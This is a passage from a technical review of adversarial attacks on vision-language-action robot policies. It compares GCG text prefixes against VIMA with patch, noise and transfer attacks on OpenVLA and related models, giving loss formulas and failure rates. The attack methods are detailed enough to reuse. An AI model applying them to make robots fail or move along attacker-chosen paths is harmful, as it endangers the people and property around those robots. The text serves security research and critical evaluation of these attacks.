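| Scene Understanding | 0.0% | 0.89% | 24.67% | 26.67% | 75.11% | +74.22 |
| Rotate | 0.5% | 0.44% | 26.67% | 80.22% | 63.78% | +63.34 |
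| Novel Noun | 0.0% | 0.67% | 0.67% | 1.56% | 19.78% | +19.11 |
| Manipulate Old Neighbor | 23.5% | 14.22% | 19.78% | 17.33% | 29.78% | +15.56 |
| Follow Order | 23.0% | 14.89% | 17.11% | 24.22% | 26.00% | +11.11 |
| Novel Adjective | 0.0% | 1.11% | 1.33% | 1.78% | 10.44% | +9.33 |
| Twist | 82.0% | 84.67% | 76.67% | 85.33% | 85.56% | +0.89 |
| Sweep without Exceeding | 7.0% | 5.56% | 6.44% | 6.22% | 6.44% | +0.88 |
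| Pick in Order then Restore | 57.0% | 46.00% | 48.67% | 47.33% | 46.44% | +0.44 |
| Rearrange then Restore | 43.5% | 65.11% | 78.44% | 61.11% | 54.67% | −10.44 |
| Rearrange | 0.0% | 28.22% | 48.22% | 20.22% | 13.78% | −14.44 |
| Average | 18.4% | 20.79% | 35.26% | 39.59% | 47.08% | +26.29 |

VIMA cannot do Twist, which requires working out an angle of rotation from a few pictures, so the new attack's score on that task, its second highest, is almost all failures that would have happened without the attack. Subtracting the average for random prefixes from each attack's average leaves 26.3 points for the new attack and 18.8 for momentum GCG. The new attack ruined about 33% of the trials that would have succeeded with a random prefix, and momentum GCG ruined about 24%. The new attack's lead is therefore proportionally larger than in the raw averages.

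Four tasks (Same Shape, Visual Manipulation, Scene Understanding and Rotate) account for about nine-tenths of the attack's total gain over random prefixes. The average gain on the other nine tasks is under four points. Scene Understanding alone accounts for half of the attack's lead over momentum GCG.

The wording of the instructions may explain part of this pattern. The prefix came from a task whose instruction has the form "Put this into that". The instructions for Scene Understanding and Same Shape also begin with "Put", and the attack works very well on both. In Novel Noun, the robot reads definitions of made-up words, such as "This is a blicket", before an instruction to put one thing into another, and the attack has a much weaker effect. Rotate does not fit the pattern, because the attack caused failure in 63.78% of trials even though the instruction uses a different verb. Zhao and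 colleagues did not test what makes a task vulnerable.

On Rearrange and Rearrange then Restore, the new attack's optimised prefix caused fewer failures than a random one. The difference on Rearrange was 14 points, which may be mostly chance. The prefix from gradient descent, which was ineffective on the tasks where other attacks did well, caused failure in 18.44% of Rearrange trials, ten points fewer than the random prefix, so two ineffective prefixes can differ by ten points on this task. The output attack GCG raised the failure rate by 20 points on Rearrange and 13 points on Rearrange then Restore.

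Zhao and colleagues describe their prefix as universal and say that it can attack all the other tasks. In the table, it works on new examples of the task it came from and on several other tasks, but on five of the 13 it beats random text by less than a point or not at all. Zhao and colleagues optimised the prefix on only one example. Adding up the loss over many instructions, as Zou and colleagues did with requests to chatbots, might produce a prefix that works on more of VIMA's tasks.

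The strong results are still striking because VIMA is usually not very sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Jiang and colleagues found that randomly swapping words in the instruction reduced average success at this level only from 81.5% to 78.2%, even though the swaps could change the meaning. Hiding some words reduced it to 80.8%. Pictures in the instruction often identify the objects, so the robot can still succeed when the text is garbled. The adversarial prefix leaves every word and picture of the instruction intact but causes failure in more than 80% of Visual Manipulation trials, so it must be doing more than adding confusion.

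### Which features made the difference

Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with different losses and with prefixes of 10, 25 and 48 tokens to find out which part of it mattered. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over all tasks.

| Loss | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 48 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete output | 19% | 34% | 51% |
| Continuous action features | 29% | 51% | 53% |
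| Continuous and cross-attention features | 33% | 41% | 56% |
| Continuous and self-attention features | 34% | 47% | 69% |

Targeting the continuous action vector instead of the output raised the attack success rate by 10 points with a 10-token prefix, 17 points with 25 tokens, and only 2 points with 48. A longer prefix gives the search more options, which seems to help the output loss perform nearly as well.

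The distillation part of the attack, which adds the self-attention features, has a less consistent effect. It raised ASR from 29% to 34% at 10 tokens and from 53% to 69% at 48, but lowered it from 51% to 47% at 25. The main comparison with other attacks used 25 tokens, so the lead over momentum GCG there is evidence for attacking the continuous action vector, but not for adversarial distillation.

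The best evidence for distillation is the 16-point gain at 48 tokens. Zhao and colleagues emphasise this gain and the 17-point gain of the continuous loss at 25 tokens, the largest that each change produced. They do not discuss why the self-attention loss reduced ASR at 25 tokens. The two losses may compete, since the token that disturbs the middle layers most is not always the one that shifts the action most, or the reduction may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between seeds, but the random and gradient-descent prefixes, neither of which had much effect, had averages almost two points apart. Optimised prefixes could easily vary more, so the differences of four or five points at the shorter lengths are weak evidence in either direction. The 16-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single prefix length.

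Using cross-attention features changed ASR by +4, −10 and +3 points at the three lengths. Self-attention features did at least slightly better at every length, although cross-attention might seem the better target because the prefix enters the controller there. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' preference for self-attention but does not confirm their explanation for it. They did not test the self-attention loss alone, so the results do not show whether disturbing the middle of the network would be enough without also targeting the action vector.

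The full attack's success rate kept rising with prefix length, from 33.83% at 10 tokens to 68.75% at 48. Momentum GCG stopped improving beyond 25 tokens, and the length of a random prefix made little difference. The extra features slow the search, but an attacker has to run it only once and can do so before approaching the robot.

### Does discretisation protect the robot?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness of the older attacks to the robustness of discretised actions, citing two papers on discretisation in reinforcement learning and their own results. Their explanation is partly right, but it conflates how discretisation affects the robot with how it affects the attacker's search.

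When the robot runs, the bins absorb small disturbances whichever loss the attacker used. The continuous loss bypasses the action decoder only during the search, so a prefix found with it must still change the choices of the twelve action heads to affect the robot's movement. Any advantage of the continuous loss must therefore come from leading the search to better prefixes.

Zhao and colleagues state that the baselines used the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. These change smoothly with the input, so a gradient existed. The formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{discrete}}$ suggests instead that the baselines measured only the final choice of bin, which would have left no gradient to follow and could have obstructed the search.

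It may still have been very small. Suppose that an action head is choosing between two bins and gives the correct one a logit of 6 and the other a logit of 0. The probability of the correct bin is

$$p = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^0} \approx 0.9975,$$

and the derivative of this probability with respect to the correct bin's own logit is

$$p(1-p) \approx 0.0025.$$

This is about a hundredth of the maximum of 0.25. Using the logarithm of the probability does not solve the problem at the start of an attack, because its derivative is $1-p$, which is also about 0.0025 here.

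A small gradient is less of a problem for this search than for ordinary gradient descent. GCG uses the gradient only to rank possible token swaps, and the ranking stays the same if every estimate shrinks by the same factor. But VIMA makes twelve choices for each action, and some are more certain than others. If the loss sums over these choices, a head with a probability of 0.6 for its preferred bin has a derivative of 0.24, almost a hundred times that of the head in the example. The search will then concentrate on the least certain choices, which may not affect whether the task succeeds. In Visual Manipulation, the object only has to end up inside the container, so the task may still succeed if an attack changes only the object's rotation. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so this is only a possible explanation for the weaker output attacks.

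An attacker can avoid the problem without using intermediate features by computing the loss from logits instead of probabilities, as Carlini and Wagner did. The difference between the two logits, 6 − 0, has a derivative of 1 with respect to the correct bin's logit no matter how confident the model is. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with attacks on probabilities but not with attacks on logits, so their experiment cannot separate the benefit of using a feature from the benefit of avoiding the softmax.

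A targeted attack also gets a stronger signal from the output. For policies with discrete actions, *UniTexture* (2026) optimises a texture to maximise the log-probability of the token for a chosen action value. It uses a different loss for continuous actions. The chosen token is usually very unlikely at the start. If its probability is $q$, the derivative of $\log q$ with respect to its logit is $1-q$, which is then close to 1. An attack on a correct choice that the policy is confident in gets almost no gradient through the same softmax.

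The VIMA results also show that output attacks can succeed despite the bins. Momentum GCG caused failure in 80.22% of trials on Rotate, where it beat the new attack, and in 88.89% on Same Shape. In the comparison of losses, the output loss reached 51% with 48 tokens, just behind the continuous loss at 53%. The data show that the continuous action vector is a better target than the output probabilities when the prefix is short, but they do not show that discretisation is the reason. Zhao and colleagues did not compare two otherwise identical policies, one with bins and one with continuous outputs, under equally well-designed attacks, which would be a convincing test of whether the bins offer protection.

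### Transfer to a smaller model

Zhao and colleagues also tested prefixes made on the 200-million-parameter model against a VIMA model with 92 million parameters. The new attack transferred better than all the baselines. With 10 tokens, it caused failure in 52.2% of trials on the smaller model, compared with 33.83% on the model the prefixes were made on.

Attacks rarely work better on a model that the attacker has not used. Zhao and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be easier to disturb with few tokens. The smaller model's ordinary failures do not explain the 18-point gap under attack. Without an attack, Jiang and colleagues measured average success rates of 79.3% for the 92-million-parameter model and 81.5% for the larger one, a gap of about two points.

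The two models learned from the same demonstrations and read instructions through the same pretrained T5 encoder, in which VIMA's developers retrained only the last two layers. A prefix therefore goes through almost the same processing in both models before it reaches their controllers, which differ in size. The larger controller has 11 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers, and the smaller has 7 blocks and vectors of 640. Zhao and colleagues did not try the prefix on a policy with another encoder, other training data or another kind of action, so the result is little evidence about attacks on an unrelated robot. They also did not report how well a prefix made directly on the smaller model would work, which would show how much effectiveness an attack loses in transfer.

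Apart from this test, all the experiments used one model in one simulator. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on a physical robot is unknown. They tested no defence, although their prefixes are strings of unrelated word fragments that even a simple text filter might catch. They scored only whether the task failed. A robot that drops a block next to the bowl counts the same as one that swings its arm into something, so the attack success rates do not measure how dangerous the failures would be.

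### Later evidence

No independent replication of the VIMA experiment is known, so its numbers come from one group's runs. Later studies of other robots are relevant to its main idea.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, also from Wuhan University, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two newer policies, π0 and RDT, without using any internal features. RDT produces actions by gradually removing noise. The researchers placed a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres in the robot's workspace and optimised its texture. They ran the robot once with a random pattern of small changes added to the texture and once with the same pattern subtracted, then used the difference between the runs to decide which way to adjust the texture. Their loss rewarded textures that made the task fail, moved the gripper off its usual path or made it change direction abruptly.

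In uncluttered simulated scenes, the ball reduced task success by an average of 32.3 percentage points for RDT and 39.9 for π0 over 13 tasks. Yang and colleagues then 3D-printed the ball and tested it on a physical two-armed robot. Over five tasks, π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4%, and RDT's fell from 43.2% to 17.6%. An attacker can therefore greatly reduce task success by observing only what the robot does, but must run it many times. The optimisation took about a week on a powerful graphics card.

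Each of the two Wuhan studies lacks a control that the other has. Yang and colleagues report success without the ball for every task, which makes it possible to calculate a relative ASR. But they did not test a ball with a random texture, so some of the failures may come from having an unfamiliar object on the table. Zhao and colleagues tested random prefixes but did not report success without a prefix.

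*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) gives more direct evidence that internal features matter. It added a penalty to an existing patch attack on VLA models for changing the visual features of the parts of the image that show the robot. When the penalty was small, the patch still distorted those features and often made the robot fail. A large penalty kept the features closer to normal and made the attack about as weak as a patch of random noise, which shows that the attack depended heavily on disturbing them. This supports the general reasoning of Zhao and colleagues, although it concerns images instead of text, and features of the robot's body instead of self-attention over its history.

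## 2025: from the action output to the image embedding

In November 2024, the same month as the attack on VIMA, another group attacked OpenVLA without targeting any intermediate features. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) optimised patches that distort the movements the model outputs. They presented the work at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025, the same month that EDPA, a patch attack on the image embedding, appeared.

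### Three attacks on the movement

OpenVLA describes each movement with seven numbers, each chosen from bins about 0.007 apart on a scale from roughly −1 to 1. Shifting a number by one bin barely changes what the arm does, so Wang and colleagues designed losses that favour large errors or a particular wrong value.

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes a number towards whichever end of its range is further from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.3, it pushes towards −1. The final choice of bin gives no gradient, so the attack uses the average of all the bin values, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If $p_k$ is the probability of bin $k$, $y_k$ is its value and $y_{\text{far}}$ is the far end of the range, the attacker minimises

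$$\Big(\sum_k p_k\, y_k - y_{\text{far}}\Big)^2,$$

added up over all the numbers under attack.

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) uses only the three numbers that change the gripper's position, and treats them as an arrow in space. If $y$ is the correct arrow and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the arrow under attack, the attacker minimises

$$\alpha \cos(y_{\text{adv}}, y) + \beta\, \frac{1}{\left\| y_{\text{adv}} - y \right\|_2}.$$

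The cosine term turns the gripper away from its correct direction, and the other term increases the distance between the two vectors. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 0.8 and 0.2.

The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) raises the probability of the attacker's chosen bin in every frame to make the model output that bin's value. In the main tests this value was zero, which stops the arm from moving along an axis or turning about it.

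Each patch covered 5% of the image and was placed where it hid neither the objects nor the robot. Wang and colleagues optimised their patches on the version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO's Long tasks and tested them on the versions for all four LIBERO task sets. They also tested random noise and a standard output attack, which only makes the correct bins less probable. In these tests, UADA and the standard attack targeted the three position numbers, and TMA set all three to zero. The table shows how often the robot failed.

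| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.8% | 14.8% | 21.0% | 48.4% | 28.3% |
| Standard output attack | 100% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 96.2% | 77.8% | 88.0% | 96.8% | 89.7% |
| TMA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

UADA reduced average task success from 76.5% to zero, while the standard attack reduced it to 0.5%. UADA's advantage is that it causes larger errors. When both attacks targeted only the first of the seven numbers, UADA's average error was 21.0% of the largest possible error, compared with 14.1% for the standard attack. Larger errors may be more dangerous because a sweeping movement can hit something, but the failure rate does not measure that danger.

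These results are hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' view that discretised actions resist output attacks. The standard attack's gradient passes through the softmax and can become very small when the model is confident, yet the attack almost always worked. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues used an optimiser that scales up small gradients. An attacker can also adjust a patch's pixels gradually, whereas the attack on VIMA had to replace whole tokens.

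In attacks on a single number, setting the sideways or vertical movement to zero caused failure in over 99% of trials, but setting the rotation about the x-axis to zero did so in only 67.6%. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks, such as picking up a bowl, do not need this rotation. An attack can therefore fully control an output while the robot still completes its task.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* also tested a printed UADA patch on a physical robot arm. According to the supplement, the test counted only tasks the policy could do without the patch, so the failure rate of about 43% resembles a relative ASR. The paper does not report how often the arm failed with a random printed patch.

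### Adversarial text for OpenVLA

In June 2025, Jones, Robey and colleagues published *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*. Yan and colleagues describe it as the first text attack on VLA models to use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the token search that Zhao and colleagues had used to find their VIMA prefix. Jones and colleagues guided the search by the model's response instead of the internal features that Zhao and colleagues had used. Jones and colleagues also optimised text on one model and used it on others whose weights the attacker cannot read.

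Yan and colleagues ran their own GCG search on OpenVLA, with a loss on the action, as part of a set of attacks called VLA-Fool. The robot failed in 79.23% of trials on average, but it failed in 82.26% when they added unoptimised, code-like text after the instruction. On VIMA, by contrast, the optimised prefix had beaten random text by 26 points.

The VLA-Fool figures are also hard to interpret because Yan and colleagues do not list a failure rate for unaltered instructions. They stopped each trial after 200 steps, while *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* allowed up to 520 on the Long tasks, so the robot may sometimes have failed because it ran out of time. The experiment shows that strange text easily disrupts OpenVLA, but not that the gradient search helps.

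Attacks that keep the instruction readable tend to be weaker. Yan and colleagues allowed only substitutions such as the vague "the one" for "the black bowl", and measured failure rates between 39.88% and 74.11%. *SABER*, a later attack that needs no access to the model's weights, reduced task success by an average of 20.6% across several VLA models. None of these experiments compared an output loss with a feature loss using the same text search, so they do not show whether the VIMA method would have an advantage on OpenVLA.

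### EDPA and the image embedding

Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like a robot arm's joints, although the losses used to optimize the patches concerned only the robot's movement. They suspected that the model had learned to rely on the appearance of the few robots in its training data.

*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pasted an ordinary picture of a robot arm, without any optimisation, into the camera image. OpenVLA failed in 66.2% of the Spatial tasks, compared with 26.8% for random noise. On the Goal tasks, the picture did little more than noise (28.8% against 24.6%). An output attack on OpenVLA may therefore work largely by giving the image misleading visual features. If so, an attacker could target those features directly, without using the rest of the model to compute the attack.

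*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which targets the image embedding instead of the action output. The attacker needs access to the visual encoder, the projector and the vectors that represent the words of the instruction, but not to the language backbone, the action head or any information about the robot.

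EDPA combines two losses, both of which the attacker maximises. Let $\mathbf{p}_i$ be the embedding of image cell $i$ without the patch and $\mathbf{p}'_i$ the embedding of the same cell with it. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between clean cell $i$ and patched cell $j$. The contrastive loss, which separates the clean and patched embeddings, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

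Here $N$ is the number of cells, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect $q_i$. The fraction $q_i$ is large when a clean cell resembles its own patched version more than it resembles the other patched cells. Raising the loss makes this match harder to find. For example, if every patched cell had the same embedding, all matches would be equally good, so with OpenVLA's 256 cells each $q_i$ would be 1/256 and the loss would be about 5.5.

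The alignment loss measures how much the patch changes the similarity between the image and the instruction. With $\mathbf{w}_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th of $M$ instruction tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)-\cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\right|.$$

(The headings of these two formulas are swapped in the preprint, but its text makes clear which is which.) In the main experiments, the contrastive loss had a weight of 0.8 and the alignment loss 0.2.

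### A small example of the two losses

Suppose that a cell has the clean embedding (1, 0), that the patch changes it to (0.6, 0.8), and that the instruction contains one token with the vector (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length one, so the cosine similarity of two of them is the sum of the products of their entries:

- clean and patched: $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.60$
- clean and instruction: $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.80$
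- patched and instruction: $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96$

The patch moved the embedding far from its original direction but made it more similar to the instruction. The alignment loss takes the absolute value of the change in similarity, 0.16, so it rewards a patch equally for making an irrelevant cell look relevant or a relevant cell look irrelevant.

If the patch moves the embedding further, to (0.28, 0.96), its similarity to the clean embedding falls to 0.28, but its similarity to the instruction returns to 0.80, the same as without the patch. The alignment loss is then zero despite the much larger change. The similarity to the instruction cannot change, however, unless the embedding does.

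The contrastive loss also depends on the other cells. If a second cell's embedding is (0, 1) both with and without the patch, and $\tau$ is 1, then moving the first cell's embedding from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) raises the first cell's term in the loss from 0.31 to 0.44. The second cell's term rises more, from 0.31 to 0.60, because the first cell's embedding is now close to the second's. An attacker can therefore increase this loss by making the embeddings of different parts of the scene more similar.

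### What EDPA did to the robots

EDPA made OpenVLA fail every trial on all four LIBERO sets. A patch optimised only on Spatial scenes also made the model fail every trial on the other three, so the attacker did not need images from the task under attack.

Xu and colleagues looked at which parts of the image the instruction's words attended to. Normally these were the robot arm and the relevant objects, and a random patch changed this little. With an EDPA patch in the corner of the image, attention moved to the patch in both the first and last layers of the language backbone. EDPA's losses do not include attention, so the shift came from the disturbed image embedding, whose effect carried through the whole backbone.

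Xu and colleagues varied the weights of the two losses to find out which loss mattered. Either loss alone produced an effective patch on OpenVLA. The weights also made little difference on OpenVLA-OFT, the variant with continuous actions.

The average failure rate on OpenVLA-OFT was 64.8% with EDPA and 14.3% with random noise. This policy uses a second camera on the wrist, and Xu and colleagues put a separate patch in each camera's image, which a single sticker could not do. EDPA was weaker against π0, a flow-matching policy. Xu and colleagues did not test an output attack on either policy, because UADA and UPA rely on details of OpenVLA. But an attacker with full access to OpenVLA-OFT could maximise the error in its continuous actions. Without a test of such an attack, it is unclear how EDPA compares with output attacks on this policy.

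VLA-Fool includes an attack similar to the alignment half of EDPA. Yan and colleagues maximised the change in similarity between image cells and instruction tokens, but altered the instruction as well as the image. OpenVLA then failed in 95.6% to 100% of trials, depending on the set of tasks the attack came from. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking this alignment is both sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. The result supports sufficiency, subject to the earlier caution about short trials. Showing necessity would require evidence that the robot never fails while the alignment is intact, but a robot can fail for other reasons, such as a poor grasp.

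### ADVLA and faint noise

In November 2025, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked the same part of OpenVLA with faint noise instead of a patch. Their attacker reads only the visual encoder and the projector. If $F(x)$ is the projector's output for the clean image and $F(x')$ its output for the altered one, the attacker maximises

$$1 - \cos\left(F(x'), F(x)\right),$$

while changing each pixel by at most a few of its 255 brightness levels. The attack has to start from an image with a little random noise. On the clean image itself the similarity is already at its maximum, where the gradient is zero.

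The attacker solves this problem again for every camera frame. With a limit of four brightness levels and six steps per frame, OpenVLA failed in all trials, while random noise made it fail in about 25%. With a limit of two levels and two steps, the attack made it fail in 39.15% of trials.

Zhang and colleagues also used the encoder's attention map, which shows the cells that most influence its output, to decide where to perturb. In their images these cells lay mainly on the robot arm. They tested three uses of the map:

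- multiplying the gradient at each pixel by the attention that the pixel receives;
- changing only the cells with the highest attention, about 10% of the image;
- changing any pixel but computing the loss only on the cells with the highest attention.

The map hardly increased the number of failures. At the two-level limit, weighting the gradient raised the failure rate from 39.15% to 47.35%, and the other two methods made no real difference. Each step of the published algorithm uses only the sign of the gradient, which a positive weight does not change, so the weighting should have almost no effect. The code may differ from the algorithm, or the gain may have some other cause.

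The map is more useful for hiding the attack, because changing only a tenth of the cells caused as many failures as changing the whole image. Zhang and colleagues did not try a random tenth, so it is unclear how much the choice of cells matters.

ADVLA requires much more control over the robot than a sticker does, because the attacker must intercept the camera feed and alter each frame before the policy receives it. Each step takes about 0.06 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so six steps take 0.36 seconds, about twice as long as OpenVLA's normal cycle. Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours to optimise one UADA patch, but an attacker can reuse the patch without further computation.

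### Do embedding attacks cause more failures?

ADVLA and UADA both reach a 100% failure rate on OpenVLA, but they differ in how much of the image they change and how often. The equal rates are therefore weak evidence of how attacking embeddings compares with attacking outputs. Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing EDPA, UADA and UPA, all with patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image.

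| LIBERO set | No patch | Random noise | UADA | UPA | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% | 34.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Object | 12.0% | 39.2% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Goal | 26.9% | 37.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Long | 48.1% | 74.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Average | 25.3% | 46.7% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 100% |

EDPA's lead averages 2.6 points and comes mostly from the Object tasks. Xu and colleagues call the difference marginal. It may not be due to attacking embeddings instead of outputs, since UADA patches of the same size reached 100% on all four sets in Wang and colleagues' own tests.

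The results of output attacks depend heavily on how researchers set them up. When Fu and colleagues reran UADA on the Spatial tasks, it caused failure in 100% of trials when it targeted all three position numbers, but in only 38.8% when it targeted just the first. Wang and colleagues had measured 100% when targeting just the first. Fu and colleagues ran a quarter as many rounds of optimisation, which may explain part of the gap. Their own attack on visual features also reached 100% within 30 rounds, so a feature loss may need less computation to reach the same result.

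OpenVLA is so easy to attack that results on it cannot distinguish one strong attack from another. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports 100% attack success for another white-box method. Giving the attacker less data makes the test harder. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* let the attacker optimise a patch on only the first 30 frames of a task, and average failure rates for UADA, UPA and TMA fell to between 55% and 59%.

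The paper's own attack combines a feature loss with an output loss. The feature loss shifts the model's attention away from the objects that the instruction names, and the output loss steers the gripper onto a sharply curved path. Both use the same patch size and the same method of placing the patch, so testing each alone gives a direct comparison:

| Loss, 30 frames | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
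|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 63.6% | 72.1% | 59.4% | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Gripper path only | 60.8% | 78.9% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Both | 73.8% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 86.6% | 81.0% |

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* therefore shows no clear advantage for either kind of loss alone, except on the Long tasks, but the combination is 14 points better than the stronger of the two. Zhao and colleagues' attack on VIMA also combined a loss near the output with one on earlier features. With its longest prefix, that attack did best using the combined loss. UADA's 12% failure rate on the Long tasks with ten frames should be treated with caution, because it is far below the 46% to 48% that other groups measured with no patch. The baseline in these experiments must have been different.

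On current evidence, embedding attacks do not cause many more failures on OpenVLA than a well-tuned output attack with a patch of the same size. Their main advantage is that they require less access. An attacker with grey-box access to the encoder can compute EDPA's loss but not UADA's. EDPA's loss also works on policies with different kinds of action.

This advantage shrinks if the attacker has only an older version of the encoder. Xu and colleagues optimised EDPA patches on the public base models and tested them on the versions trained further for LIBERO. OpenVLA's average failure rate was 75%, compared with 46.7% for random noise and 100% for patches optimised on the tested model's own encoder.

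It is unclear whether output attacks do better or worse in this situation. Wang and colleagues optimised UADA patches on the base model, using recordings of real robots, and measured failure rates of 96.8% to 100% on the LIBERO versions. Fu and colleagues repeated this with the same base model and dataset, and measured a failure rate of about 36% for the UADA patch that targets all three position numbers, hardly more than the 32% for random noise.

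Output attacks keep one clear advantage, since the attacker can aim for a particular movement, as TMA does. EDPA and ADVLA only push features away from their normal values. *ADVEDM* (2025) shows how this can limit an attacker in systems where a vision-language model writes a plan and other software carries it out. When an attack distorts the embedding of the whole image, the model often fails to find the objects, and the system takes no action. In one driving test, three such attacks produced a valid but wrong decision for only 14.8% to 17.3% of images.

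*ADVEDM*'s attack also needs only the encoders, but it changes the features of a single object. To remove an object, it finds the image cells whose embeddings best match the object's name and makes them resemble blank cells, while keeping the features of the other cells close to normal. This produced valid but wrong decisions for 74.5% of the driving images, and wrong plans for 68.8% of images in a test with a robot arm. OpenVLA cannot report a missing object, because it outputs a movement whatever the image contains. But an attacker who wants it to pick up the wrong item, rather than just fail, would also need to leave most of the scene's features intact.

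## Late 2025 and 2026: using one model's features to attack another

EDPA, the 2025 patch attack on image embeddings, works best when the attacker has the victim's own visual encoder. In November 2025, Lu, Yu and colleagues introduced UPA-RFAS (Universal Patch Attack via Robust Feature, Attention, and Semantics) in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. It is meant for an attacker who cannot inspect any part of the victim policy. The attacker optimises a patch on a surrogate policy, such as a public version of OpenVLA, and uses it unchanged on other policies. Lu and colleagues presented the attack at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026.

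### What two models have in common

A small change to an image that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the victim's loss if the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses this argument to explain why some attacks transfer and others do not. Part of the surrogate's gradient is specific to that model, and changing the image along that part may have no effect on another model.

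Policies are likely to differ in their action outputs. For example, OpenVLA chooses among bins, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs real numbers. Policies tend to have more in common at the visual stage, because developers build many of them from the same few pretrained encoders.

Lu and colleagues measured how similar a surrogate's visual features are to a victim's. They gave both models the same images, recorded the features after the projector, and fitted a linear map from the surrogate's features to the victim's. The map explained about 65% of the variance in the victim's features (R² ≈ 0.654). They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of features in each model that rise and fall together. The best-matching combinations had correlations close to 1.

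The two models therefore share much of their visual representation, but a linear map leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. Canonical correlation analysis finds the best matches first, so the top few can score highly even if the rest match poorly. Lu and colleagues also do not say whether any of the images contained a patch, although an attacker needs the two models' features to match on patched images.

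### A lower bound on the victim's feature shift

Lu and colleagues turn the similarity into an assumption. Let $f_s(x)$ be the surrogate's features for image $x$ and $f_v(x)$ the victim's, both written as rows of numbers. They assume that some matrix $A$ links the two, apart from a residual $e(x)$:

$$f_v(x) = f_s(x)\,A + e(x).$$

Let $x'$ be the same image with a patch. The patch shifts the surrogate's features by $\Delta z = f_s(x') - f_s(x)$ and the victim's by $\Delta g = f_v(x') - f_v(x)$. Subtracting the equation for $x$ from the one for $x'$ gives

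$$\Delta g = \Delta z\,A + \big(e(x') - e(x)\big).$$

The smallest singular value of $A$, written $\sigma_{\min}$, is the factor by which $A$ scales the vectors that it shrinks the most. The first term is therefore at least $\sigma_{\min}\|\Delta z\|$ long. If the residual changes by at most $\varepsilon$, it can cancel at most that much of the first term, so

$$\|\Delta g\| \ \geq\ \sigma_{\min}\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon.$$

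Suppose that $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.5, the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 4, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The victim's features must then move by at least

$$0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 = 1.5.$$

If $\sigma_{\min}$ is only 0.05, the same calculation gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A shift can't have a negative length, so the bound guarantees no effect unless the attacker shifts the surrogate's features by more than 10.

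Lu and colleagues do not report $\sigma_{\min}$ or $\varepsilon$ for any pair of models, so it is unknown whether the bound guarantees anything in practice. There is some reason to doubt it, because they conclude that the models share a low-dimensional subspace, so only some directions in the surrogate's feature space matter to the victim. A map that nearly ignores the other directions has a $\sigma_{\min}$ close to zero. The assumption also requires both models' feature vectors to have the same number of dimensions. If the victim's have fewer, any linear map must send some nonzero surrogate shifts to zero.

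A patch can still transfer when the bound guarantees nothing, because the bound describes the direction that transfers worst and the attacker may find a better one. For example, a map might keep the first of two features unchanged and multiply the second by 0.05. A shift of 4 in the first feature then moves the victim's features by 4, while the same shift in the second moves them by only 0.2.

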